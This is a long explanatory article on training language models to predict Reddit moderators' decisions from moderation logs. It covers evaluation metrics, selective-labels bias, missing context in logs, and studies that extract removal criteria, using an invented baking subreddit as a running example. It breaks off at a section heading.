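# Training language models on moderator actions, and the risks of learning from one moderator

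## What does it mean to train a model on a moderator's actions?

Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each have their own subject and rules. Volunteer moderators run most of the discussion, deciding which posts and comments stay up in their subreddit. A moderation action is a recorded decision by a moderator, such as approving or removing a comment, locking a thread or banning a user. Reddit keeps each subreddit's actions in a moderation log, usually with the moderator's name, the target and the time, and sometimes with a reason.

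Such a log pairs each piece of writing with the moderator's decision on it, and machine learning uses pairs like these. Training a model on a moderator's actions means adjusting it until it outputs the decision the moderator would probably have made on a comment that was not in the log. Nothing in the training procedure checks whether the moderator's decisions were good.

### From a report to a decision

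Most Reddit comments appear immediately. A reader who thinks a comment breaks a rule can report it. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based tool, checks new comments for patterns the moderators have set, such as keywords, and flags the matches or holds them back. Reported and matching comments go to the moderation queue, where a moderator approves each one, removes it, marks it as spam or locks the thread.

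Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, 106 of whom used the moderation queue. Of those 106, 56 worked straight down the list at least some of the time. Others put readers' reports ahead of AutoModerator's matches, or the reverse, or cleared the obvious cases before the hard ones.

Moderators often need more than the comment itself to make a decision. Over 84% of the respondents at least sometimes left the queue to find more context. They read the rest of the thread, looked up the user's history, checked the log for earlier actions or asked a colleague. One moderator of a subreddit about books searched the web to find out whether a cover belonged to a real book. A model that receives only the comment may therefore lack facts that the moderator used to decide.

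The work also takes a lot of unpaid time. Of the 100 respondents whose hours Bajpai and Chandrasekharan report, 34 spent more than ten hours a week on it, and 14 of those spent more than twenty. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents had at some point found themselves handling the same item as a colleague, which is particularly irritating when there is a backlog. Generative AI has since added to the load. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes keeping out machine-written text as a new and gruelling job for volunteers. Gilbert is a researcher and also moderates r/AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer history questions.

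Reddit moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one half-year. Reddit attributed 68.6% of those removals to automated systems such as AutoModerator, which leaves roughly 25 million that people removed by hand. Keyword rules handle many of these poorly because they can miss insults that contain no rude words and flag rude words that aren't insults. Communities hope that a model trained on past decisions could catch some of what the rules miss.

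### One log entry, followed through

Take an invented subreddit for amateur bakers. A beginner writes that a third loaf in a row has come out flat, and another member replies, "Have you considered buying bread?" A reader reports the reply. A moderator named Ana removes it, and the log gains an entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Moderator | Ana |
| Action | Remove comment |
| Target | "Have you considered buying bread?" |
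| Time | 14 March, 21:40 |
| Reason | Rule 2: be kind to beginners |

To turn the entry into a training example, a developer splits it into an input and a label. The label is the answer, here "remove", and the input is the information the model will have when it decides. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used the comment, the message before it and the subreddit's rules. The message before it matters a good deal in Ana's case, since the same five words would be sensible advice to someone who needs forty sandwiches by noon. This format leaves out Ana's name and the time.

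The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Suppose the model at first gives "remove" a probability of 0.30 for this example. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The training program shifts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. If the probability rises to 0.45, the error falls to about 0.80. Each example changes the model only a little, but the changes add up when a pattern recurs across thousands of examples. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 15 subreddits, on 8,000 comments apiece. Moderators had removed half of the comments and left up the other half, though they had not necessarily read and approved the ones that stayed up.

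A week later another beginner asks why a sourdough starter has died, and someone answers, "Some people should stick to toast." The reply shares no words with the one Ana removed. If the training has worked, the model still gives "remove" a high probability, say 0.85, because sarcastic replies to beginners usually had that label in the training data. The 0.85 is a prediction of how likely Ana would be to remove the reply, and the community still has to decide how to use it.

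### How to score the predictions

A model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. Developers therefore use a held-out test, which evaluates the model on examples kept out of training. Zhan and colleagues held out a fifth of their data, or 2,000 comments per subreddit.

Suppose that Ana's held-out test has 1,000 comments, of which she removed 50. (That is close to the 5% or so of antisocial comments that earlier research estimated for popular subreddits.) The model removes 60 comments, and 40 of these are among Ana's 50. Precision is the share of the model's removals that are correct, so it is 40/60, or 67%. Recall is the share of the content that should be removed that the model does remove, so it is 40/50, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

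F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Plain accuracy would be misleading. The model agrees with Ana on 970 of 1,000 comments, or 97%, but a program that never removed anything would score 95%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals, so both classes count equally. The model's F1 on approvals is 0.98 and its macro-F1 is 0.86, while the program that removes nothing has a macro-F1 of 0.49.

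Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the community removes only comments that score above 0.9, it makes fewer wrong removals but misses more bad comments. The balance also differs between models. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, large general-purpose models working from the written rules scored 8 points higher on precision and 22 points lower on recall than small fine-tuned models. The comparison used models from 2024 and removals from 2016 and 2017, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would rank.

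All of these measures count a model's decision as correct if it matches the moderator's, even if the moderator was wrong. Zhan and colleagues inspected some of the models' errors on r/changemyview, where users award a "delta" to whoever changes their mind. The fine-tuned models were marked wrong for removing several throwaway comments about deltas that the moderators had left up. But a rule forbade misuse of the delta, and moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were right and that the moderators had probably missed these comments.

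### Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, and retrieval

Fine-tuning builds past decisions into the model's parameters. If Ana's community changes a rule, the old pattern stays until someone retrains the model.

A language model can also use past decisions without any training. A developer puts a few of them in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the new comment, and the model follows their pattern. Zhan and colleagues tried this with two or four examples picked at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini either improved slightly or got worse, perhaps because a random pair of old removals is unlikely to be relevant to the new comment.

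Retrieval picks examples that resemble the new comment. A program turns the new comment and every past comment into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest matches. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this with Jev, a model that reads ordinary text but returns a fixed choice and a confidence score instead of prose. Jev had to identify which rule a Reddit comment broke, if any. Across six large communities, its accuracy was 52.7% with the written rules alone and 65.1% when it also received the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit.

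On a test set covering a wider range of communities, the past cases improved Jev's score by less, from 48.4% to 53.6%. Half of the comments in that set broke no rule, so a program that found no violations would have scored 50%. The past cases therefore moved Jev from slightly below that baseline to slightly above it. A second model, Laya, did slightly worse with the same help in the six large communities. Retrieval does have a practical advantage that these scores don't measure, which is that a moderator can see which old cases went into a decision and quickly delete a bad one. But Mazzoni and Failla point out that seeing an inconsistent or biased precedent does not remove it.

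Past decisions can also be used only to score a model's answers. *The Gray Area* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received a comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to predict "approve" or "remove". The prompt included no past decisions. The researchers scored the predictions against the moderators' final actions, using macro-F1.

### What the community lets the model do

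The same prediction of 0.85 can have very different consequences, depending on how the model is used. In the mildest case, the model only ranks the queue. Comments with a high predicted chance of removal go to the top, and a moderator still opens every comment. A wrong score then only delays some reviews, and moderators who now sort the queue by their own rules of thumb might not notice much difference.

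A model can also advise, either by suggesting a decision to Ana or by suggesting how the team should decide. *Venire* (2024) describes a tool of the second kind, built on top of Reddit's queue. It uses the moderation log to predict how each member of the team would respond to a new case, and recommends that several of them vote when it predicts disagreement. People still make every decision, though a tired moderator may come to accept suggestions without reading the comment.

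The model can also remove comments without human review. Communities often allow this only when the model's confidence is high enough. In the six large communities, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence was at least 0.8 on 45% of its decisions, and 79.5% of those were correct, compared with 65.1% overall. Confidence is therefore useful for sorting cases for human review, but it seems a much weaker basis for removing comments unsupervised, since about one in five confident decisions was wrong. On posts from the social network Bluesky, where Jev only had to separate safe from unsafe, its confidence was at least 0.8 on about 72% of decisions, and 94% of those were correct.

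Reddit's Rules Hub uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a subreddit's rule (Android Authority, 2026). Moderators choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to them for review or removes it automatically. Over 700 communities had tested it by August 2026, with a wider release due later that year. The tool works from written rules rather than a log of moderator actions, but moderators would face the same choice with a model trained on a log.

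### Christiano's "virtual moderation"

The idea of having a model stand in for a particular moderator is older than the language models that make it practical. Paul Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, proposed "virtual moderation" in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, a post on the blog The Sideways View. He wanted to share the work of moderating a forum without letting a popular vote set its standards.

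A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments. A model learns to predict those judgements, and the forum treats its predictions for all the other comments as if the moderator had made them. The evidence for the predictions comes from the readers. Their votes were the main input, and the moderator's verdict was the target. In its simplest form, one could write such a model as a weighted sum:

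score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is +1 if the first reader voted the comment up, −1 if they voted it down and 0 if they did not vote, and the other readers' votes are coded the same way. Training sets the weights so that comments the moderator approved score high and comments the moderator hid score low. Readers whose votes tend to match the moderator's decisions get large weights. Suppose three readers with weights of 0.1 each vote a joke up, and one with a weight of 0.9 votes it down. The score is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the forum hides the joke even though three of the four readers voted it up. A reader who reliably votes up comments the moderator hides gets a negative weight, so their upvotes count against a comment.

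Christiano imagined eventually predicting each reader's own taste, so that everyone could see a different selection of the same discussion. Dai (2016) took up the idea six days later in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, and the discussion there turned to how a forum should use its moderator's limited attention. One suggestion was to send the moderator the posts on which different predictions disagreed.

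Virtual moderation depended on readers voting, because the model had nothing to predict from without their votes. Christiano thought in 2016 that a system might eventually judge a comment from its text, but that machine learning was not nearly good enough yet and people would learn to word their comments to get past it. Votes can be manipulated too, for instance by fake accounts that vote in a set pattern. Some early readers had a more basic doubt, that a small forum would supply little data and one person could read everything on it anyway.

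A language model that reads the text doesn't depend on votes, so it can score a comment as soon as it appears, even in a subreddit where hardly anyone votes. Training it on the moderator's existing log, instead of on verdicts given specially for the purpose, saves a lot of effort but changes the data. Christiano's forum could choose which comments its moderator judged, whereas a log mostly covers comments that readers or filters happened to flag.

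It also changes what the model can learn from the moderator. Suppose Ana privately dislikes exclamation marks. A model that works from votes can reproduce this dislike only if some readers' votes happen to match it, and probably none do. A model that reads the comments can learn it directly, because its training data includes both the exclamation marks and Ana's decisions.

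## What does a moderation log contain, and what is missing from it?

The invented log entry for Ana's removal had five fields. A real entry has a few more, which aPRAW's *Subreddit Moderation*, a page of documentation for a Python library that reads Reddit data, lists by name. The main ones would look like this in Ana's case:

| Field | Contents | Ana's entry |
|---|---|---|
| action | Type of action | Remove comment |
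| mod | Username of whoever acted | Ana |
| created_utc | Date and time | 14 March, 21:40 |
| target_author | Who wrote the post or comment | The member who replied |
| target_body | Its text | "Have you considered buying bread?" |
| target_title | Its title, if it is a post | Empty |
| target_permalink | A link to it | A link to the reply |
| details, description | Notes on the action, if there are any | Rule 2: be kind to beginners |

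Banning a user or changing the subreddit's appearance also creates an entry, so a developer has to pick out the approvals and removals first. The developer also has to check the "mod" field, which doesn't always name a moderator of the subreddit. AutoModerator's removals appear under its own name. Other removals come from Reddit's spam filters or its staff, as lyra (2026), a blogger and former moderator, explains in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*. A model trained on those entries learns the company's decisions as well as Ana's.

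*On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) reports that Reddit shows a subreddit's moderation log only to that subreddit's moderators, and that the log goes back only 90 days. A team that wants a year of training data therefore needs copies of the log that were saved before the older entries expired.

### How some communities publish their logs

Outsiders can study these logs mainly because of a Reddit account called publicmodlogs. Mumberthrax, who helped set it up, explains in the forum post *Transparency and Accountability* that a subreddit's moderators invite the account to join them but give it no permissions, so it can only view the log. Reddit generates a feed of the log for the account, and publicmodlogs makes the feed's address public. According to Mumberthrax, Reddit had once considered offering public logs itself. It dropped the idea after moderators of some large subreddits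 objected that refusing to take part would make them look bad, and that users would hound them over individual decisions.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, by Guo and Caine, reports that 340 subreddits were taking part in October 2019. Half of them had an average of about two users online at a time, while the busiest had almost 2,300. Guo and Caine downloaded up to 500 of the latest log entries from each subreddit, 36,514 in all, along with 527,763 posts and comments that had stayed up over the same three months. Dividing one total by the other would not give a meaningful removal rate, because 500 entries might cover all three months in a quiet subreddit but only a small part of that period in a busy one.

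This data may become harder to get. Reddit announced that on November 13, 2026, it would stop supporting RSS feeds, the format Mumberthrax's post describes, and that in March 2027 it would end the remaining public access to its programming interface. Reddit gave scraping and automated abuse as its reason for ending RSS, according to the announcements quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). Samory's example of a public log uses a different format of the same feed, which may or may not outlast the RSS version. Communities that export their own logs with a script will probably have to move that script to Reddit's Developer Platform, where the company is sending existing apps and bots.

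### Lemmy's public logs

Lemmy is a non-commercial alternative to Reddit that runs on thousands of separate servers. Its moderation logs are public by default, so researchers don't need communities to volunteer them. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues used these logs to build a dataset of 19,016 removed comments from 413 communities.

Lemmy communities usually post their rules in their self-descriptions, and the logs also let researchers retrieve each description as it stood at the time of a removal. A developer using an old Reddit log might easily pair a removal with a rule that the moderators wrote a year later. Samory and colleagues kept only removals with a stated reason and matched each reason to a rule. The moderator had cited the rule by number in 80% of cases, and a program matched the rest by comparing the wording.

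These labels are unusually clean, partly because the researchers excluded mass removals, comments that moderators later reinstated and comments whose original text was gone. But the other half of the dataset has the same weakness as most Reddit data. Its 21,518 "safe" comments are a random sample of those that moderators had not removed, and there is no evidence that a moderator ever looked at them.

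### 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits

*The Gray Area* uses the largest set of Reddit logs discussed here, covering five years and 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments. The researchers identified 783 human moderators and 67 bots. This is a lot of data for this field, but much of it is weak evidence of what a moderator thought of a particular comment.

Bots took 44.1% of the actions, about 28,000 per bot compared with roughly 3,000 per human moderator. Many of the bots' decisions rely on keywords, and some are absurd. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the phrase "too entrenched in education" under a ban on transgender topics because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". A model trained on such labels learns to imitate a keyword filter the community already has, including its mistakes.

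The obvious remedy is to drop the bots, which requires identifying them. *The Gray Area* relies on usernames that contain strings such as "auto" or "bot", which can miss a script running under an ordinary name. Samory also looked for accounts that took a suspicious number of actions or acted twice within a second, then checked the candidates by hand. He still kept the bots in his data, reasoning that they presumably enforce rules the moderators would have enforced themselves. That seems reasonable for a well-made spam filter, but much less so for "tren".

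Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or 16%, have an interpretable reason attached to any action. Without a reason, the label "remove" covers an advertisement, a threat and a comment that is too short, and the model has to infer what they have in common. Even a stated reason may describe how readers reacted rather than the comment itself. For example, some entries record only that the comment attracted more than ten reports.

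Almost 40% of the comments are in the log because moderators put the whole thread under review. Suppose a thread in Ana's subreddit about a bakery's politics gets out of hand and she removes all 200 comments. One of them is a polite question about oven temperature. It now has the label "remove", and nothing in its text explains why. If Ana restores the thread the next morning, the insults get the label "approve" in the same way. The researchers left these comments out when they analysed the reasons for moderators' decisions, and anyone training a model would be wise to do likewise. (The bot actions, the missing reasons and the whole-thread reviews overlap, so one can't subtract them one after another to find how many good labels remain.)

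The researchers chose 24 subreddits that had opted into public logging, picking those with the most data, including enough disputed cases to study. The dataset therefore leans towards political and controversial communities such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and a model trained on it might misjudge tone in less contentious ones, such as a forum for amateur bakers.

The data also stop on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the researchers wanted to avoid any effect of language models on moderation. A model trained on them can therefore learn little about removing machine-written posts, which is now a large part of the job. Since September 2026, Reddit has been extending Rules Hub, its language-model tool, to communities that never set up AutoModerator, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). If the tool's removals end up in newer logs, a model trained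 on those logs will partly be copying another model.

### What the log leaves out

A log entry contains the comment but not the conversation around it, which Ana needed to judge the reply about buying bread. The link can be used to fetch the rest of the thread, but only if the thread still exists and the participants haven't deleted their messages.

The user's history is missing too. Ana may remove a mild remark because its author has been needling beginners for weeks, and approve the same remark from a regular who is usually kind. A developer can reconstruct part of that history by searching the log for the author's name, but the search won't find comments that annoyed Ana without leading to any action.

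Moderators also privately discuss cases with each other and answer messages from users. *The Gray Area* acknowledges that public logs don't include this work. In the log, an approval that followed a long argument among four moderators or an apology from the user looks the same as one that took two seconds.

The largest omission is comments that a moderator saw and left alone. If Ana reads a sarcastic reply on her subreddit and decides it's fine, she has made a judgement, but Reddit creates no entry because she took no action. The log looks the same as if she had never seen the reply. In both cases, the reply counts as never-reviewed content, meaning content that stayed up without any recorded decision.

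### Selective labels

Labels exist only for the comments that someone chose to review, and those comments are not typical of the rest. Researchers call these selective labels. The difficulty is easiest to see with probabilities. Let "remove" mean that Ana would remove a comment if she looked at it, and "reviewed" mean that she made a recorded decision about it. A log with both approvals and removals allows a model to estimate

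P(remove | text, reviewed)

which is the chance that Ana removes a comment with this text, given that it came up for review. A model that is going to judge every comment in the subreddit needs

P(remove | text)

which is the chance that she would remove a comment with this text, whether or not it came up. The two are related as follows:

P(remove | text) = P(remove | text, reviewed) × P(reviewed | text) + P(remove | text, not reviewed) × P(not reviewed | text)

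The log has no information about P(remove | text, not reviewed), because no decisions exist for those comments.

Suppose people in Ana's subreddit write "Did you even read the recipe?" 100 times in a year. Readers report 20 of these comments, mostly from quarrels, and Ana removes 15 and approves 5. The other 80 are mostly friends teasing each other. Ana never reviews them, but she would have removed 4. The log includes only her decisions on the 20 reported comments, so its removal rate is 15/20, or 75%. If she had reviewed all 100, she would have removed 19, or 19%. A model trained on the log alone would greatly overestimate how often Ana would remove this comment.

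The two probabilities would be equal if review depended only on a comment's text, or on other things that didn't affect Ana's decision. But readers see the thread and often know the people in it, so the circumstances that lead them to report a comment are often the same ones that lead Ana to remove it.

Many developers have no approvals, so they use comments that were never reviewed instead. This treats P(remove | text, not reviewed) as zero. In the example it gives an estimate of 15%, which happens to be close to the truth, but the estimate is less accurate when many violations go unnoticed. It also changes what the model learns, because a comment can count as a removal only if somebody noticed it first.

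### What moderators approve

Samory measured how much this substitution matters. He collected over 4 million actions, covering more than two years, from more than 400 subreddits with public logs. He kept 49 English-language subreddits that each had at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments, and added comments from the same subreddits that no moderator had reviewed. He discarded comments shorter than 50 characters, which would have excluded Ana's bread case. He also discarded comments on which moderators had taken conflicting actions. This removed many of the hardest cases, so the real task is probably harder than his results suggest.

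The approved comments included sarcasm, swearing, arguments about race and ideology, and many complaints about moderators, such as "Time for the mods to delete every single post again." Subreddits that volunteer to publish their logs may well attract more such comments than others.

Samory next compared up to 500 approved, 500 removed and 500 never-reviewed comments from each subreddit. He scored them for toxicity with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. He also counted words in categories such as anger and swearing, measured how complex the prose was and looked at readers' votes. He expressed each score relative to the norm in its subreddit to allow for differences between communities.

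On most measures, approved comments fell between removed and never-reviewed comments, but closer to the removed ones. They were angrier and more toxic than never-reviewed comments, with more swearing and more use of "you". They also had the most complex prose and the highest votes of the three groups, which fits the idea that moderators were approving heated but worthwhile arguments.

Samory also used a language model to find the removed comment and the never-reviewed comment closest in meaning to each approved one. In two-thirds of subreddits, the never-reviewed comments were closer. When he picked comments at random instead, the never-reviewed comments were closer in about half of subreddits. His finding that approved comments resemble removed ones therefore holds for tone and style, but not consistently for meaning.

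He then trained simple classifiers for each subreddit. They used only the words in a comment, giving more weight to rarer words, and learned from equal numbers of comments in each class. One set learned to tell removed comments from never-reviewed ones, as moderation models usually do, and the other learned to tell removed comments from approved ones. Samory tested both on held-out comments of both sorts and repeated the procedure ten times. These are the median accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

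| Training data | Tested on removed and never-reviewed | Tested on removed and approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved | 60% | 66% |

The usual method looks best under the usual test, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on decisions that moderators had actually made. It recognised only 46% of approved comments as acceptable, so it would have removed over half of them.

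The classifiers tended to misjudge approved comments that contained swearing, sexual references or accusations, and they did better on comments that bots had approved. But these patterns explained only a small part of the errors, so a list of permitted swear words would not fix the problem.

Samory also tested substitutes for approved comments, for developers who can't get approval records. Never-reviewed comments with very low votes worked best, raising the share of approved comments that the classifier kept from 46% to 54%. Comments similar to removed ones raised it to 53%. Overall accuracy rose only from 58% to 59% in both cases. Highly toxic never-reviewed comments worked worst, perhaps because many of them broke the rules without anyone noticing.

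These were basic classifiers even in 2021, and a current language model would understand far more of what a comment means. But it would still learn from the same labels. If those labels mainly separate comments people flagged from those nobody flagged, a stronger model may simply learn that distinction better.

### A perfect score on the wrong task

Suppose Ana's subreddit receives 100,000 comments in a year. Moderators remove 1,200, approve 800 and never review the other 98,000. A developer trains a model on the removed and never-reviewed comments, and it learns to predict perfectly whether a comment will be reviewed, but learns nothing about whether moderators will then remove or approve it.

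On a held-out test of removed and never-reviewed comments, this model has 100% precision and recall, because every removed comment came up for review and none of the others did. The community then lets it remove comments by itself. It removes 2,000 comments, of which moderators would have removed 1,200 and approved 800, so its precision is now 60%. Its accuracy is still high, at 99.2%, even though it removes every comment that moderators would have reviewed and kept.

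The never-reviewed comments can also hide violations that the model misses. If Ana would have removed 2% of them, they contain 1,960 violations, more than the moderators caught. The model leaves all of these up, so its real recall is 1,200 out of 3,160, or 38%. The test didn't show this because it counted each of those comments as correctly left alone.

Training on the 1,200 removals and 800 approvals instead would teach the model something about Ana's decisions, but the training data would include no ordinary comments. Samory's similar classifiers classified only 59% of never-reviewed comments as acceptable. At that rate, the model would remove about 40,000 of the 98,000. A developer could reduce that number by requiring a higher score for removal, but a model trained only on arguments would still be poorly suited to judging ordinary threads, such as one about rye flour.

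It makes more sense to use such a model only on comments already in the queue, where P(remove | text, reviewed) is the right quantity. The model that predicts review is also useful, because it can find comments that a person should look at. Samory suggests that future work could chain classifiers together. In Ana's subreddit, the first would send 2,000 comments to the queue, and the second would recommend which 800 to keep. The second task is much harder, and Samory's own classifiers did it with 66% accuracy.

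## What would a model learn from actions that it would not learn from comments?

A developer might reasonably look for something better to train on than a log with so many gaps, but the other records from Ana's subreddit contain little evidence of which comments she removes. Those records are the comments its members write, the comments its moderators write, and its rules. All three are easier to get than the log, and a model can learn something useful from each.

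### Four kinds of training data

Training a language model on members' comments teaches it to write like them. It would learn that bakers call the inside of a loaf the crumb, and that members often suggest adding more water. It would learn much less about moderation. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so an archive collected later mostly contains comments that moderators approved or never saw, and the violations they missed aren't labeled. The model can learn that a certain insult is rare in the subreddit, but rarity doesn't show whether Ana would remove a comment, since questions about Estonian rye are also rare and she welcomes them.

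Moderators' comments teach a model how they justify their decisions. Ana might reply to a removed joke with "Everyone's first loaf was a brick, please be patient." After training on a few hundred such replies, a model could imitate her tone and cite the principles she appeals to. But she only writes these replies when she thinks an explanation is worth the effort, and a principle that explains one of her decisions well may not predict her others.

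A small example of this comes from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In a 2026 discussion of the site's moderation, a user wanted to know how Oliver Habryka would answer a policy question. Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the site, and was the site's chief moderator for a long time, according to Ruby, who has led the LessWrong team. The user gave the discussion to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which picked two of the possible answers as likely, but Habryka's real answer was closer to a third. Gemini's explanation, which the user had found plausible, was that Habryka wanted authors to moderate the discussions of their own posts, so the cost of site moderators would not matter much to him. Another participant thought a newer model with more of Habryka's past writing might do better. This is a single anecdote about an explanation, and nobody tested whether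 a model could predict his moderation decisions.

Written rules have the advantage that they cover cases that haven't come up yet. They are usually vague, though. "Be kind to beginners" doesn't settle whether a joke about buying bread is unkind enough to remove. It is also hard to tell from a list of rules which ones the moderators care about. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, compared subreddits' rules with their removals. Many of the rules concerned format and content, but the removals were more often for incivility and harassment, and moderators didn't enforce most of the rules at all. (The researchers only counted removals that a moderator had publicly explained, so moderators may have enforced some of the other rules silently.)

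Logged actions show which comments moderators allow and which they remove in practice. If Ana removes "Have you considered buying bread?" and approves "Have you considered weighing the flour?", a model can learn something about her standard that it couldn't learn from the rules or her replies. But most log entries include no usable reason, so several explanations often fit the same removals.

### Five removals and three rules

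Suppose Ana has removed these five comments, all by a member called gluten_tag:

1. "Only an idiot would buy a bread machine."
2. "Your bread machine has more sense than you do."
3. "Bread machines are for people too lazy to knead."
4. "Nobody asked about your bread machine, clown."
5. "You and your bread machine deserve each other."

Ana may be removing insults. She may have banned the topic of bread machines, which has caused trouble before. Or she may simply be tired of gluten_tag. All three rules predict all five removals, so nothing in these examples favours one over another. The way to tell them apart is to find comments on which they disagree:

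| New comment | Author | If Ana removes insults | If she bans the topic | If she dislikes the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My bread machine makes a decent rye." | Another member | Approve | Remove | Approve |
| "Only an idiot would use cold butter." | Another member | Remove | Approve | Approve |
| "Try a longer second rise." | gluten_tag | Approve | Approve | Remove |

If Ana removes the polite comment about rye, the topic rule is the only one of the three that fits. If she approves it, her decision on the comment about butter distinguishes between the other two, because removing it would point to insults and approving it would point to gluten_tag.

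Real standards can also combine these features. Ana might tolerate insults in general but remove them in arguments about bread machines. A comment either has or lacks each of the three features, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of comment. A rule assigns approval or removal to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five removed comments are all of the same kind, so they determine the decision for only that kind and leave 2⁷ = 128 rules that fit perfectly, including one that removes every comment in the subreddit.

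Approvals of ordinary comments would rule out that one and many others. Training tends to favour simple patterns, but "remove insults" and "remove comments that mention bread machines" are about equally simple. A model might well learn the second rule, since the phrase appears in all five comments while the insults are all different. It would then remove a beginner's question about which machine to buy. A held-out test from the same log might not reveal the problem. If every comment in the test is either an insult about bread machines by gluten_tag or a polite comment about something else by another member, all three rules get the same score.

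Leaving usernames out of the training data makes the third rule harder to learn, but not impossible. If gluten_tag signs off every comment with "cheers", a model can learn to treat "cheers" as grounds for removal. Asking Ana for her reasons would also help, but she might cite the rule about kindness for all five comments without realising that the username had made her less patient.

### Extracting criteria from past removals

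In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which patterns models learn from real removals. They used Reddit comments that moderators had removed between May 2016 and March 2017, and added an equal number of other comments from the same subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a separate model based on BERT, an early and fairly small language model.

Their method splits each comment in two. One part is a stretch of words picked at random, and the other is the rest of the comment with a gap where the stretch was. The model scores the parts separately, and the training program compares the sum of the scores with what the moderators did. In a simplified form:

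P(remove) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ + s₂))

Suppose a model scores the sentence "Only an idiot would use cold butter" by giving "an idiot" 2.0 and the rest −0.5. The sum is 1.5, which corresponds to a 0.82 probability of removal. Because the model has learned to score fragments, it can also score "an idiot" alone, which gives a probability of 0.88. Kim and colleagues scored thousands of words and phrases this way in 60 subreddits, producing a table of how strongly each one predicts removal in each community.

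For example, "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games and 0.58 in r/politics, where the subject is harder to avoid. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, compared with an average of 0.56, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies.

Before treating such scores as moderation criteria, the researchers checked how well the model predicted removals. They tested it on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits, alongside an ordinary BERT classifier and ChatGPT:

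| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, fine-tuned for each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Split model, scoring two parts of the comment | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Split model, averaging over three-word stretches | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen removed comment a higher score than a randomly chosen one that stayed up. It is probably a better guide here than F1. If half of the test comments were removals, as in the rest of the data, a program that removed everything would have an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.69 would be only slightly better.

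When it used whole comments, the split model almost matched the ordinary classifier. But the table of expressions relies on short fragments, so the third row is the fairer measure of that table. Short phrases seem to account for much of what the classifier learned, though clearly not all. ChatGPT did no better when the researchers gave it the subreddit's official rules, which suggests that some of the criteria were not in the rules.

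Kim and colleagues looked for these unwritten criteria in the two communities where the fine-tuned classifier outperformed ChatGPT the most. In r/Games, the names of games and companies had unusually high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies, which no general rule about civility or quality obviously covers. "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored highly, apparently because the moderators were strict about staying on topic.

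The other community was r/fantasyfootball, a forum for people who manage imaginary teams of real players. Phrases such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use" predicted removal there. A written rule banned separate threads about a user's own team, and people asking for advice about their team tend to use these phrases. But the data didn't include which thread a comment was in, so the model could learn only the phrases. It might flag the same question in a thread where the moderators allowed it.

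### Neutral mentions of moderators

Kim and colleagues used the word "mod" to test what a classifier had learned. The word's score averaged 0.68 across subreddits and exceeded 0.9 in 12 of them. Moderators often remove complaints about moderation, so a classifier could be responding to the complaints or just to the word. To distinguish the two, the researchers had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism. Like the polite comment about a bread machine, these comments keep one feature and remove the other.

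Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50 comments. The classifiers might have flagged them only because they sounded unnatural, so the researchers also checked real comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod". The classifiers may therefore have learned a real dislike of the subject in some communities.

That 90% seems to come from the balanced data, however, and if so it needs adjusting, because half of the comments in that data were removals, compared with about 5% on Reddit. A removal rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Changing the share of removals from 50% to 5% divides those odds by 19, which gives 9 to 19, or a removal rate of about 32%. So even in a subreddit at the 90% mark, moderators probably left up about two-thirds of the comments that mention a "mod", and a classifier that removed all of them would be much harsher than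 the moderators were.

Personal attacks such as "you are an idiot" had an average score of 0.84, and milder ones such as "you have no idea" averaged 0.56, but these scores also varied between communities. Some communities were unusually tolerant of a particular sort of remark. Kim and colleagues suggest that telling strangers what to do may be more acceptable where people have come for advice. They also warn that models like theirs may learn chance associations instead of what moderators intended.

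### Predicting which rule a comment broke

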